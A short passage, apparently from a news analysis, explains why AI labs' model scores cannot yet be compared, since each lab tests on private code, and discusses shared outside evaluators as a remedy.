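The labs' scores are not yet comparable either. Each company tests its models on its own private code, and Kaplan says outsiders can therefore compare how fast the scores fall but not the scores themselves. Suleyman's claim that Microsoft's 0.819 was close to OpenAI's figure means little unless the two companies used similar text. The Rupture Brief says OpenAI's proposals named no outside body to verify the results, while Kaplan's included evaluators working inside the labs. An evaluator could use the same secret collection of text to test every company's models. The scores would then be comparable and harder to manipulate,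 but the test would still miss anything the models learned afterwards.
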